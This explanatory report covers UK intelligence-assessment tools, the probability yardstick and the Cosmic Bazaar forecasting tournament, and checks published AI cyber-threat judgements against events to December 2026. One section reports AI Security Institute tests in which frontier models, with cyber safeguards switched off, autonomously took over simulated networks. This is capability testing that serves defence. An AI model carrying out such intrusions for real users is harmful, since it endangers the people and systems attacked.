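# UK intelligence-assessment methods applied to forecasting technology and AI risk

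## How the probability yardstick and Cosmic Bazaar work

Intelligence assessment interprets incomplete and often conflicting information to inform government decisions. In the United Kingdom, the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), a name used for both the official and the team around them, sets the standards for this work across government. PHIA maintains two tools for dealing with uncertainty. The probability yardstick ties seven verbal terms, such as "unlikely" and "highly likely", to percentage ranges, so that analysts and ministers understand each term in roughly the same way. Cosmic Bazaar is an internal forecasting tournament in which officials give percentage probabilities for dated questions and receive a score once the outcome is known. Both tools developed around conventional security questions, but officials have since applied them to artificial intelligence (AI)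 and other emerging technology.

The PHIA post dates from 2005. It followed the 2004 Butler Review of intelligence on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction, which recommended that the government consider making analysis a specialism with its own career structure. The post is part of the Joint Intelligence Organisation, which writes assessments for the Prime Minister and the National Security Council. A civil service profession for intelligence analysts came in 2013, according to PHIA's *Professional Development Framework for all-source intelligence assessment*, and PHIA now heads that profession, which has more than 1,700 members.

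The Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment was first called the Professional Head of Intelligence Analysis, and Powerbase's wiki entry, *Professional Head of Intelligence Analysis*, still uses the old title. The exact date of the change is unclear, but it came no later than February 2023, when INFER (2023), a forecasting platform that supports the US government, used "Assessment" in announcing joint technology questions with Cosmic Bazaar. The new title fits the Joint Intelligence Organisation's vocabulary, in which analysis means finding and fitting together the pieces of a jigsaw, and assessment means describing the whole picture while some pieces are still missing.

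### The seven bands

Defence Intelligence, part of the armed forces' Strategic Command, developed a common probability yardstick in the early 2000s, and an updated version spread across the intelligence community. Many members of the public first saw its terms during the war in Ukraine, when Defence Intelligence used them in regular updates on Twitter. Defence Intelligence (2023) published an explanation of the scale in February of that year. PHIA's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) gives a slightly revised version, dated 24 March 2025.

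| Term | 2023 | March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | 0–5% | above 0% to about 5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% | about 10% to about 20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% | about 25% to about 35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% | about 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% | about 55% to about 75% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% | about 80% to about 90% |
| Almost certain | 95–100% | about 95% to just under 100% |

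Both versions use the same terms. The later one marks most limits as approximate and excludes 0% and 100% from the two end bands, so no term covers an impossibility or a certainty. It also has no term for exactly 50%. "Realistic possibility" is the term most likely to mislead a newcomer, because on the yardstick it means slightly less than even odds, while in ordinary speech it can mean anything one would be unwise to rule out.

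Six gaps of five percentage points separate the bands and together take up 30 points of the scale. Defence Intelligence says it uses the gaps because a continuous scale would give a false impression of accuracy. If "likely" ended at 77% and "highly likely" began at 78%, the choice of word would imply that an analyst could tell those two numbers apart. With the gap, an analyst whose private estimate is 78% has to decide which of two clearly separate descriptions fits better.

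PHIA gives a similar reason for using words at all. Most intelligence judgements do not rest on quantitative data, so a figure such as 55% would look more exact than it is. The yardstick is also meant to stop analysts from hiding behind words like "might", which suggest a judgement without making one. PHIA's common analytical standards tell analysts to use the yardstick for their judgements and to explain any other probability wording. (The National Risk Register, the government's public list of major risks, has a likelihood scale of its own.)

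*A Roadmap to Implementing Probabilistic Forecasting Methods* (Ciocca, Horowitz and Rosen, 2022) drew on 25 interviews with American policy experts and former analysts, most of whom preferred percentages to verbal terms. One suggested rounding to the nearest 5% so as not to oversell the method. The paper also criticises the American scale for putting 55% and 80% under the same word, "likely". The British band is only slightly narrower. In The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former US analyst argues that seven bands are too many and that four would get more use. The writer recalls that only a tiny share of the thousands of assessments they worked on used the official scale. This is one person's recollection of American practice, but it suggests that analysts may not use the scale their manual prescribes.

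### Probability, confidence and chains of reasoning

Alongside the probability of an event, British analysts give a confidence rating of High, Moderate or Low, which describes how sound and stable the basis for that probability is. To choose the rating, they use PHIA's evaluation tool to assess the information they had, how rigorously they examined it, and how complex or fast-moving the subject is. They then explain in writing where the remaining uncertainty comes from and, where possible, what would reduce it.

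Two judgements can have the same probability but different levels of confidence. Someone who has tossed a coin ten thousand times and seen about five thousand heads can give 50% for the next toss with high confidence. Someone judging whether a foreign minister will resign this month from one second-hand report might also say 50%, but should attach low confidence, because the next report could change the figure substantially. Probability and confidence are easy to confuse. Ciocca and colleagues, for example, gloss the American range for "likely" as a moderate level of confidence, which is the confusion that the separate ratings are meant to prevent.

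Neither tool does an analyst's arithmetic. Suppose an assessment holds that a hostile group will probably acquire some tool, will probably manage to use it, and will probably get past the target's defences. Each step is "likely", 55–75%. If the steps are independent, the chance that all three happen lies between

0.55 × 0.55 × 0.55 ≈ 0.17 and 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75 ≈ 0.42.

If each of the three steps has a 65% probability, the middle of the "likely" band, the combined probability is about 27%, which is "unlikely" on the yardstick. Across the whole "likely" band, the result ranges from "highly unlikely" to the bottom of "realistic possibility". A reader who has seen "likely" three times probably won't expect so low a result. Even three "highly likely" steps give a combined probability of only 51% to 73%.

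The 27% figure assumes that the steps are independent, but success at one step often makes the next easier. A group able to acquire the tool, for example, may well be able to use it. The joint chance is then the chance of the first step, multiplied by the chance of the second given the first and the chance of the third given both. If the three steps always succeed or fail together, the joint chance is as high as that of a single step. The conclusion therefore need not be as weak as 27%, but an author who still calls it "likely" should explain how the steps are linked.

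### What readers make of the words

PHIA chose terms and ranges to match an average reader's understanding as closely as possible, but individual readers' interpretations vary a lot. When Ciocca and colleagues asked their interviewees what percentage they would attach to "moderately likely", most answers fell between 50% and 75%, with a mean of about 56%. The group was small, and the phrase is not on the British scale.

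Wintle, Fraser and colleagues tested the American scale in *Verbal Probabilities* (2019). In an online experiment, they showed 924 people statements containing the official terms and asked what numbers the statements conveyed. Some participants saw the range in brackets straight after the term, some could click to open the full table, some could hover over the term to reveal the range, and a control group saw the terms alone. On average, 32% of the control group's interpretations agreed with the official meaning. Brackets raised this to 66%, and clicking and hovering helped little. Budescu, Broomell and Por had similarly found in 2009 that people reading sentences from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change strayed from the official meanings even when they had the guidelines to hand.

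A key that appears once in a document, away from the sentences it applies to, seems closer to the click-through table than to the brackets. On this evidence, British assessments would communicate better if they printed the range every time they used a term, as in "likely (55–75%)". PHIA's worry about false precision is a good argument against a bare "63%" but a weak one against a range it already publishes. Printing the range would reduce misreadings but not eliminate them, since a third of interpretations still missed the official meaning with the brackets in place.

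### Cosmic Bazaar, from question to score

The yardstick makes a judgement clearer but doesn't show whether it was accurate. An analyst can write "likely" forty times without ever checking how many of those judgements came true. Cosmic Bazaar, which opened in April 2020, counts how many forecasts come true. The Economist's *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* (2021) described civil servants, diplomats, police officers and spies logging on each morning to forecast whether China would invade Taiwan by a particular date, or how far covid rates would fall.

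The process starts with a question that has a deadline and a rule for settling it, which forecasters call resolution. One example, in the style of American intelligence forecasting, is whether two armed groups will have a lethal confrontation before 1 January 2014, defined as at least 100 deaths within a week, with at least ten on each side. People who disagree about the conflict can still agree on the answer to this question, which would be harder if it were only whether the fighting will get worse.

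Participants then enter a percentage anonymously. The Economist pointed out that this lets a junior data scientist dispute a veteran ambassador's forecast and reasoning without deferring to rank. Participants may use only public information, and the site is unclassified, so officials can log on from home or abroad. They debate the reasons for their forecasts, vote up comments they find perceptive, attend seminars by experts, and revise their numbers as news comes in. A sudden shift in the crowd's figure can serve as an early warning.

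Cosmic Bazaar is a prediction poll, which collects probabilities directly and combines them. In a prediction market, people instead trade shares in an outcome with money or points, and the price serves as the forecast. The simplest way to combine a poll's forecasts is to take the mean or median. The Good Judgment Project, an American research team whose work helped inspire Cosmic Bazaar, used a more complex method. According to Arc Digital's *Superforecasters in the Cosmic Bazaar*, by a former intelligence officer, the team gave more weight to forecasters with good records and then moved the result away from 50%, so that an average of 80% became 95% and one of 30% became 15%. Squaring the odds does almost exactly this, turning four to one (80%) into sixteen to one (94%). The reasoning is that each person has only part of the available information and is rightly cautious, while the group has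 more of it and can be more confident.

The last step is to score the forecasts. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), averaged over all questions. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. Someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25.

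Squaring the error gives forecasters a reason to report what they think. If the true chance of an event is p and a forecaster states q, the expected score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)², which is smallest when q equals p. For a true chance of 70%, a forecaster who says 70% can expect a score of 0.21, while one who exaggerates to 90% can expect 0.25, no better than someone who always says 50%. The score on one question is little evidence of skill, since even an accurate forecast of 70% will score badly three times in ten. A record over many questions also shows whether a forecaster is well calibrated, meaning that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time.

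The prizes are virtual badges and branded notebooks. The organisers also wanted the tournament to identify consistently good forecasters they could call on in a crisis, and to check for blind spots while the government was focused on covid. Charlie Edwards, who trained British intelligence analysts, told The Economist that the top 20 or so forecasters were "incredibly accurate". In October 2020, answers to a question on Mozambique suggested that the risk of jihadist activity was greater than officials had thought, and others in government took a closer look. By the following April, the forecasts were reaching policy teams on covid and counter-terrorism.

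The need for a clear answer also limits what Cosmic Bazaar can cover. Ministers tend to ask what Russia wants, or whether China will become more aggressive, and answers to such questions can't be scored. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who led the Good Judgment Project, calls this the "rigour-relevance trade-off". One remedy is to break the large question into smaller ones. Forecasters might estimate the chance that China seizes an island by a certain date if it is becoming more aggressive, and the chance if it is not. Whether China seizes the island would then be evidence of whether it is becoming more aggressive. The Economist reported in 2021 that it was too early to know whether this worked.

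By April 2021 Cosmic Bazaar had collected more than 10,000 forecasts from 1,300 people in 41 government departments and several allied countries, though only about 200 of them forecast regularly, on 30 to 40 live questions. Ciocca and colleagues reported a total of 19,000 forecasts by November 2021, and INFER reported 2,000 forecasters in February 2023. In August 2024 the Cabinet Office (2024) sought a supplier of an off-the-shelf crowd forecasting platform, and in January 2026 the Joint Intelligence Organisation still listed "crowd forecasting initiatives" among the projects on its web page. Neither mentioned Cosmic Bazaar by name. Crowd forecasting therefore seems to have remained part of PHIA's work, but it is uncertain whether it still runs as Cosmic Bazaar, and at what size.

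### Evidence that crowds improve intelligence forecasts

Ciocca and colleagues present Cosmic Bazaar as a model for the United States. They base this on how many people take part and how many places they come from, and give no accuracy figures. A writer for Arc Digital noted that the results were not public. The evidence on accuracy therefore comes mainly from American projects.

The best known is a tournament that the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, a US government research agency, ran from 2011 to 2015. Five teams and a control group gave probabilities on hundreds of questions, mostly about geopolitical events between a month and a year away. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports that the organisers picked questions to which a reasonable answer lay between 10% and 90%, so nobody could win by spotting near-certainties.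 The Good Judgment Project won. *Two directions for research on forecasting and decision* reports that, by the project's own account, its best forecasts were 35% to 72% more accurate than those of the other teams and about 34% more accurate than those of a prediction market of intelligence analysts with access to classified information. Ciocca and colleagues put the margin over the analysts' market at 25–30%.

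Even the lower figure is striking, because the losing side could read secret reports. But the margins come from a selected team using a tuned formula, so they are weaker evidence about large groups of officials. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2024) compared markets and polls, found them equally good at identifying elite forecasters, and advised managers to move towards small, select crowds. AI forecasting shows the same pattern. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a contest in which a team of the ten best bots finished statistically level with ten professional human forecasters, while a team of all 274 bots did far worse. This suggests that Cosmic Bazaar's top 20 forecasters matter more than its full group of 2,000.

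EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* summarises an analysis, published in October 2026, of about a million resolved questions and contracts on four platforms. The crowd forecasts were generally calibrated, meaning they matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas, which are the ones an intelligence service would care about most.

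Unlike the work above, a 2018 study by Stastny and Lehner tried to compare a crowd's forecasts with analysts' ordinary written work. They took 99 forecasts from American intelligence reports and posted them as questions on the intelligence agencies' own classified prediction market. Because the reports expressed their forecasts in words, five experienced analysts who had not written them read the reports they were given and estimated the probabilities implied. On a scale from 0 to 1, the market's probabilities had a mean error of 0.302, against 0.416 for the analysts' estimates of what the reports implied. The market had fresher information, but its lead did not grow when the delay between report and question was longer, which counts against that explanation.

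In *Too Soon to Tell if the US Intelligence Community Prediction Market Is More Accurate*, Mandel (2019) re-examined the data and objected to the step in which readers extracted forecasts from the reports. Each reader had given a personal forecast on the same question before opening a report. Those forecasts had a mean Brier score of 0.194, practically the same as the market's 0.188. The forecasts that the same readers extracted from the reports scored 0.252, while the personal forecasts they updated after reading scored 0.150, if anything better than the market. The five readers, working alone, therefore matched the market with their own forecasts and were less accurate only when they had to guess what the reports meant.

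Mandel also found that the readers' own views had influenced the figures they extracted from the reports. A reader's personal forecast correlated at 0.52 with the extracted figure, and the readers who forecast best also extracted the figures that scored best. Five different readers might have made the reports look better or worse. Market participants also chose their own questions and decided when to update, which analysts on assignment cannot do.

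This objection seems right. It leaves the crowd's advantage over written analysis unproven, though it doesn't show that there is none. It also makes the study better evidence about how people interpret written analysis than about how well crowds forecast. On 22 of the 83 questions where at least two people read the same report, their estimates of what it implied differed by 50 percentage points or more. Mandel proposes a direct trial that gives the same questions to a market and to analysts working in their usual way, with some of the analysts answering in official terms and others in numbers. A British version would need only a shared list of questions, with officials on Cosmic Bazaar answering in percentages and desk analysts in the words of the yardstick.

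## Yardstick judgements about AI threats, and how they turned out

Until someone runs such a trial, the best evidence on how the yardstick performs on AI comes from judgements the government has already published. One set is in *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, which the government released in October 2023, shortly before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The paper covers generative AI (systems that create text, images and other content) but not military uses. Its sources include intelligence assessments, research, expert opinion and public material. It also prints the yardstick's seven bands, so readers can convert its probability terms into numerical ranges.

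Annex B notes that the technology's progress since 2020 had greatly outpaced expert expectations, and calls a slowdown in the period to 2025 "unlikely" (25–35%). It also calls it "unlikely" that generative AI will fully automate computer hacking by 2025, and "highly unlikely" (10–20%) that open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, will be more capable than the leading commercial ones by then. It says generative AI will "almost certainly" (95–100%) make attacks easier for less skilled people.

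That last judgement appears in two versions. In the summary, generative AI enables less skilled attackers to carry out attacks that were previously beyond them. In the detailed text, it lowers the barriers for people trying to carry out such attacks. Both versions use the same yardstick term, but the second could be true and the first false, because the lowered barriers could still be too high for less skilled attackers.

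Neither Annex B nor the two later assessments discussed below give confidence ratings. The omission matters because, by the paper's own account, experts have no agreed way to measure and compare AI models, and confidence ratings are meant to show readers that kind of weakness.

### How the wording changed from 2023 to 2026

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, has assessed AI's effect on the cyber threat several times, including in *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* (January 2024) and *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* (May 2025). In both, its analysts state that they use PHIA's yardstick for every assessment, judgement or prediction. However, the 2025 assessment uses no probability term when it says that skilled attackers "will need to remain in the loop".

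On automation, the term stayed the same while the deadline moved. After Annex B's "unlikely" by 2025, the NCSC judged in January 2024 that the more advanced uses of AI in cyber operations were "unlikely" before 2025. In May 2025 the NCSC judged that the development of fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks was "unlikely" to 2027. Each judgement may have been reasonable at the time, but together they are less reassuring than they sound. If automation has a 30% chance of arriving in one period and, failing that, a 30% chance in the next, the chance of getting through both periods without it is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. Its arrival by the end of the second period is then about as likely as not. (The two ends of the band give 44% and 58%.)

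The wording on the number of attacks did change. In January 2024 the analysts judged that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of cyber attacks over the next two years. In May 2025 they judged it "highly likely" (80–90%) that AI would increase both by improving existing techniques rather than by creating new kinds of threat. The drop of one band doesn't show that they had become less sure about volume, because the later judgement also includes the claim that there would be no new kinds of threat. The 2025 assessment also opens with the judgement that AI will "almost certainly" make intrusions more effective, "leading to an increase in frequency and intensity", so it uses both terms for nearly the same event.

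In 2026 the centre moved its forecast horizon to 2028 in its newest assessment, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, and in two widely reported judgements. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, a summary of a June lecture by the centre's chief executive, Richard Horne, reports that by 2028 attackers will "likely" (55–75%) use AI to exploit known weaknesses in old technology, at scale, across critical national infrastructure. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports the judgement in the centre's November annual review that it is "highly likely" a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure will involve AI-powered malware by 2028. The higher band in November is no sign of growing alarm, because a single attack would make that judgement true, while the June one requires many.

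### What had happened by December 2026

The AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests leading models, measures automation directly by building simulated computer networks and recording how far a model can get in taking them over without human help. AISI estimates that one simulation, which has 32 steps, would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026 AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts. AISI found that a later version finished it in six of ten attempts and also completed a second simulation that no model had solved before. By this measure, nothing had automated a whole attack by the end of 2025, so the 2023 judgement matched the outcome.

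The May 2025 judgement looks weaker. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Two OpenAI models took it over in every completed run, while an older one, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that the newest model succeeded in all 12 of its runs. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what a member of the public could do with them.

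The event that the NCSC called "unlikely" seems to have happened, about 19 months after the judgement, if "development" means that such attacks exist. If only an attack by a real adversary counts, the public evidence is thinner. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations that summer, but mostly by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials, that are hardly "advanced". The first reading fits the wording better. The statement that skilled people will have to stay in the loop is more doubtful, because it allows for no exceptions and the AISI runs look like one. The NCSC's own response in December was titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*.

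The other 2023 judgements about the technology held up. AISI's tests in 2025 put open models 6 to 10 months behind the leading ones on cyber tasks, though later tests found a smaller gap. AISI also saw rapid advances in cyber capability up to February 2026, which is hard to reconcile with a slowdown. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Their performance rose steadily with each multiplication of the computing power they could use during the test, with no sign of a plateau.

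For less skilled attackers the evidence is mixed. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a controlled study in which half the participants had AI tools. The tools included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which date from around the 2025 deadlines. Across skill levels, the tools mostly gave no statistically significant benefit in completing a whole attack. This counts somewhat against a judgement of 95% or more that unskilled people would manage attacks previously beyond them, though the study may have missed a real effect and its models are weaker than those of late 2026. It counts less against the version about lower barriers, since AI might help with individual steps.

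In September and again in early November 2026, Martin reported that software makers were fixing flaws at record rates but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks. On 24 November, the NCSC announced "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attackers were combining automated tools, originally made to test defences, with cheap open models or resold access to commercial ones. The NCSC found that these attackers were faster, cheaper and more persistent than human attackers without such tools. But they were exploiting familiar weaknesses, and the tools gave the typical attacker no new capability.

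This is very close to what the centre had called "highly likely" in May 2025, and it is the clearest success in the set. However, the centre reported the outcome of its own forecast, and it announced "a marked rise" without giving a count that an outsider could check. The rise also came too late to support the January 2024 judgement, because it began eight months after that judgement's two-year period ended.

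| Date | Judgement | Range | Deadline | By December 2026 | Scorable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2023 | Generative AI fully automates hacking | 25–35% | "by 2025" | No model finished AISI's 32-step attack until April 2026 | Yes, if that test counts: did not happen |
| Oct 2023 | Open-source models more capable than leading commercial ones | 10–20% | "by 2025" | 6 to 10 months behind on cyber tasks in 2025 | Yes for cyber: did not happen |
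| Oct 2023 | Progress slows | 25–35% | "to 2025" | Rapid advances on cyber tests | Roughly: did not happen, but no agreed measure |
| Oct 2023 | Attacks become easier for less skilled people | 95–100% | None | Mostly no significant benefit in a controlled study of whole attacks | No |
| Jan 2024 | AI increases volume and impact of attacks | 95–100% | January 2026 | Marked rise reported from September 2026 | No: no baseline |
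| Jan 2024 | More advanced uses of AI in cyber operations | 25–35% | "before 2025" | No clear public evidence | No: vague, and a state could hide it |
| May 2025 | Fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks | 25–35% | "to 2027" | Two models succeeded on a hardened test network | Disputed |
| May 2025 | More volume and impact, through existing techniques | 80–90% | "to 2027" | Marked rise, with no new weaknesses | Roughly: happened, by the centre's account |
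| June 2026 | AI used at scale against old infrastructure technology | 55–75% | "by 2028" | Open | Only if "at scale" gets a number |
| Nov 2026 | AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on infrastructure | 80–90% | "by 2028" | Open | Yes, once "AI-powered" has a definition |

### Why so few of them have a clear answer

"By 2025" can mean by the first day of that year or by the last, whereas a Cosmic Bazaar question would have given an exact date. Annex B also gives the judgement that generative AI is more likely to amplify existing risks than to create new ones with two different deadlines, "by 2025" and "the next 18 months", the second of which runs from October 2023 to April 2025. The ambiguity makes no difference for automated hacking, since April 2026 is after all three possible dates.

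Whether the deadline is the start or the end of 2028 could matter a good deal for the forecasts about that year. From November 2026, the start is about 14 months away and the end about 26. Suppose the chance of an AI-assisted ransomware attack on infrastructure is 85% over the longer period, and that the risk is constant from month to month. The chance over the shorter period is then 1 − 0.15^(14/26), or about 64%. The same estimate of the risk would therefore make an attack "highly likely" by the end of 2028 but only "likely" by the start. The centre's press release, *Cyber chief*, refers to attacks "within two years", which suggests the later date.

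Some statements have no probability range. Annex B warns that by 2026 synthetic media "could" make up a large proportion of online content. That statement would have been true even if the proportion had turned out to be tiny, because "could" means only that something is possible. Comparisons also lack a range. The statement that criminals will be "less likely" to succeed in creating novel malware with AI ranks that outcome below others without giving a probability for any of them.

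A model can be better than its rivals at programming and worse at chemistry, so "more capable" needs a named test, or an average over several. AISI's cyber results provide a test after the fact, but a different measure might have shown a smaller gap between the models. Forecasters who choose the measure afterwards can also choose one that favours their forecast, perhaps without noticing.

The January 2024 assessment also assumed that no significant breakthrough in transformative AI, meaning AI with a transformative impact on society, would occur in the two years. The NCSC recommended keeping this assumption under review. Stating it openly is good practice, but the assessment gives no probability for it, so readers can't work out the overall chance of the threats described. If a breakthrough had occurred, the forecasts would no longer have applied, so they couldn't have been counted as wrong.

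### What one result shows, and what twenty would

Suppose everyone agreed that the AISI runs were the event the centre had called "unlikely". That would be some evidence against the judgement but would not prove it wrong, because an event with a 30% chance can easily happen. If a rival had put the chance at 60%, twice the centre's figure, someone who had trusted the two equally should now favour the rival by two to one. If the centre had instead said "remote chance", meaning 3%, the ratio would be twenty to one.

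By the same reasoning, "almost certain" judgements should be the easiest to discredit, since even one failure counts heavily against them. Five of the six key judgements in the NCSC's 2025 assessment use the term, but several of them could hardly fail. One is that insufficient cyber security will almost certainly increase the opportunity for attackers to misuse AI, which is close to true by definition. Annex B says that unanticipated threats will almost certainly emerge, which any surprise would confirm.

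A larger set of judgements can test whether analysts use the yardstick's terms accurately. If twenty events that analysts called "unlikely" were independent and each had a 30% chance, about six should happen. Twelve or more would happen in only about one in 200 such sets, or one in 50 if the true chance were 35%, the top of the band. A result like that would be good evidence that analysts were using "unlikely" for events whose chances were above the band. The test works less well for AI because most of these judgements depend on how fast the technology moves. If it moves faster than analysts expect, many of them fail together, so twenty judgements may contain only as much information as a handful of independent ones.

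The published set is much smaller than twenty. Four of the ten judgements in the table have at least a rough answer: automated hacking by 2025, open-source models, the slowdown, and more attacks through existing techniques. With the middle of each band as the forecast, their average Brier score is about 0.06, against 0.25 for a constant 50%. Three of the four events didn't happen, though, and a forecaster who habitually said "no" would have done even better on those three. Adding the 2025 judgement on automation raises the average to about 0.14 if the AISI runs count as the event, but leaves it at about 0.06 if the event never happens, so the choice of definition can more than double the score. These results suggest that the analysts made no glaring error by 2025, but the public papers don't yet provide enough evidence to tell whether they are well calibrated.

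### "Extremely likely" and other departures

On 3 November 2026, the day the centre released its annual review, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told a conference in London that a cyber breach was "extremely likely" in both the public and the private sector. The phrase is not on the yardstick, so it has no defined probability, though a listener might reasonably rank it above "highly likely", somewhere near 95%. As reported in *UK AI minister says a serious cyber breach is ‘extremely likely’* (Stan, 2026), the remark also gave no date and did not define a breach. RUSI reports more than 200 cyber incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its supporting ecosystem in the year to May 2026, or about four a week. The remark was an understatement if Narayan meant incidents of that size, but a far stronger claim than anything in the centre's assessments if he meant a national emergency.

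PHIA wrote its standards for analysts, so a minister breaks no rule by choosing other words. He used the phrase to argue that neither government nor business was ready, and it may have served that purpose better than "80–90%". But a listener can't tell a minister's emphasis from an analyst's estimate when both phrases end in "likely".

Official terms also change as people repeat them. The centre used "highly likely" in its judgement about ransomware, but the headline of its own press release used "facing" attacks. The Straits Times' *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026) kept the original term in the body but not in the headline. ABC News' *UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure by 2028, official says* (2026) used "will" in the headline but only "likely" in the summary. A reader could infer a probability of 100% from that headline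 or 55–75% from the summary, neither of which matches the centre's figure.

In 2025, restatements of an assessment again changed its level of certainty, one raising it and one lowering it. Pat McFadden, the minister who presented the May assessment, said that it showed AI "is going to" increase the frequency and intensity of attacks, which removed the small doubt in "almost certainly". Tech Monitor, reporting the same document, wrote that AI tools would "likely" help attackers exploit known weaknesses by 2027. The assessment used "almost certainly" for that judgement, which means a probability at least 20 percentage points higher.

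## How the National Risk Register rates AI

The government also uses PHIA's yardstick to help set scores in the National Risk Register. The register is the public version of the classified National Security Risk Assessment, and emergency planners, businesses and charities use it to decide what to prepare for. It covers acute risks, which are discrete events that may need an emergency response, such as a flood or a terrorist attack. The government treats AI as a chronic risk, a long-running pressure that erodes security or prosperity, and assesses it with a method that doesn't produce a probability.

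### How an acute risk gets its score

The department responsible for a risk first chooses a reasonable worst-case scenario, which is the worst plausible version of the event, excluding highly unlikely extremes. Every risk needs one, according to internal guidance published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), because officials would otherwise compare the best case for one risk with the worst case for another. The scores then apply to that scenario. *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (UK government, 2026) puts the likelihood of its pandemic scenario, which assumes that up to half the population falls ill, at 5–25%, so the chance of a pandemic of any severity must be higher.

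A poorly chosen scenario can mislead everyone who plans from it. Before covid, officials based their pandemic scenario on influenza. *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (Cabinet Office, 2026) reports that they have since widened their approach to cover all five routes by which a disease can spread.

The department then estimates the chance that the scenario will happen at least once within five years for accidents and natural hazards, or within two years for malicious acts such as cyber attacks, because malicious threats change faster. Departments use data, modelling and expert analysis for accidents and hazards, while for malicious acts they weigh attackers' intent and capability and the vulnerability of their targets, and use PHIA's yardstick to reach a percentage.

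Risks on the same chart are harder to compare because some are assessed over two years and others over five. If an attack has a 3% chance over two years and the rate stays constant, its chance over five years is 1 − 0.97^2.5, or about 7%, which would put it one band higher.

Officials score impact by considering seven kinds of harm, including deaths and injuries, economic damage and disruption to essential services. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2025* (2025) scores 9 to 40 deaths as 2 out of 5, and more than 1,000 deaths or a cost of tens of billions of pounds as 5. Independently chaired panels of experts from inside and outside government then challenge the department's work. Finally, officials plot the risk as a dot on a matrix of likelihood against impact. They also rate their confidence in both scores, and on each risk's own page they add lines from the dot to show the uncertainty.

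### Where "remote chance" is too broad

The 2026 guide has the same five likelihood bands as the two previous editions. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2023* (2023) matched those bands to the yardstick, as did the 2025 edition.

| Register score | Chance within the period | Matching yardstick terms |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | above 25% | Unlikely, realistic possibility, likely, highly likely, almost certain |
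| 4 | 5–25% | Highly unlikely |
| 3 | 1–5% | Remote chance |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | Remote chance |
| 1 | below 0.2% | Remote chance |

The register's likelihood bands match the yardstick only loosely. "Highly unlikely" means about 10–20% on the yardstick but 5–25% in the register, because the register has no gaps between its bands. The difference is bigger at the bottom of the scale, where three of the register's five bands fall within the yardstick's "remote chance".

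If two disasters would each kill 100,000 people, but one has a 1% chance of happening over five years and the other a 0.1% chance, an analyst using the yardstick would call both a "remote chance". The register gives the 0.1% risk a score of 1, while the 1% risk is on the border between 2 and 3. On average, preventing the 1% disaster would save 1,000 lives every five years, and preventing the other would save 100. Over fifty years, the chance of at least one such disaster is about 10% in the first case and 1% in the second.

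The gap also matters when a country faces many rare dangers at once. If it faces twenty independent risks of 1% each, the chance that at least one happens is about 18%, compared with about 2% if each risk is 0.1%. A minister told only that each risk has a "remote chance" of happening could not tell these two situations apart.

In the register, a risk of one in a thousand and a risk of one in a million both score 1 for likelihood, and an event that kills 1,001 people gets the same score for deaths as one that kills a million. The matrix therefore can't show how much worse some extreme disasters would be than others, including the worst that people fear from AI. The top likelihood band is also wide, covering everything above 25%. The government says this is because all the risks in the assessment are relatively unlikely. The band would be of little use for the cyber judgements described earlier,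 since events that the NCSC called "unlikely" and "almost certain" would both score 5.

### AI in the editions of 2023, 2025 and 2026

The government listed AI as a chronic risk in the 2023 National Risk Register, in a short entry that mostly described policy, including the upcoming AI Safety Summit and a new central team to monitor AI risks. The government acknowledged "uncertainty about [AI's] transformative impact" but did not try to measure it. Elsewhere in the register, it gave two examples of harm: more misinformation and disinformation, and a less competitive economy if the country handled AI badly.

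The January 2025 edition repeated those examples almost word for word. It also listed AI among 26 chronic risks that officials had analysed in a classified document. The UK government released a public version, the *Chronic Risks Analysis*, in July 2025. Officials explain there that probabilistic methods work less well for systemic, lasting problems. They instead reviewed the evidence, held workshops on possible futures, and mapped how the risks affect one another.

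This approach is sensible for some of AI's effects. Job losses from automation, for example, build up over years, so asking whether they will "happen" by a certain date would be artificial. But other dangers from AI are events, and it makes sense to ask whether they will happen within five years.

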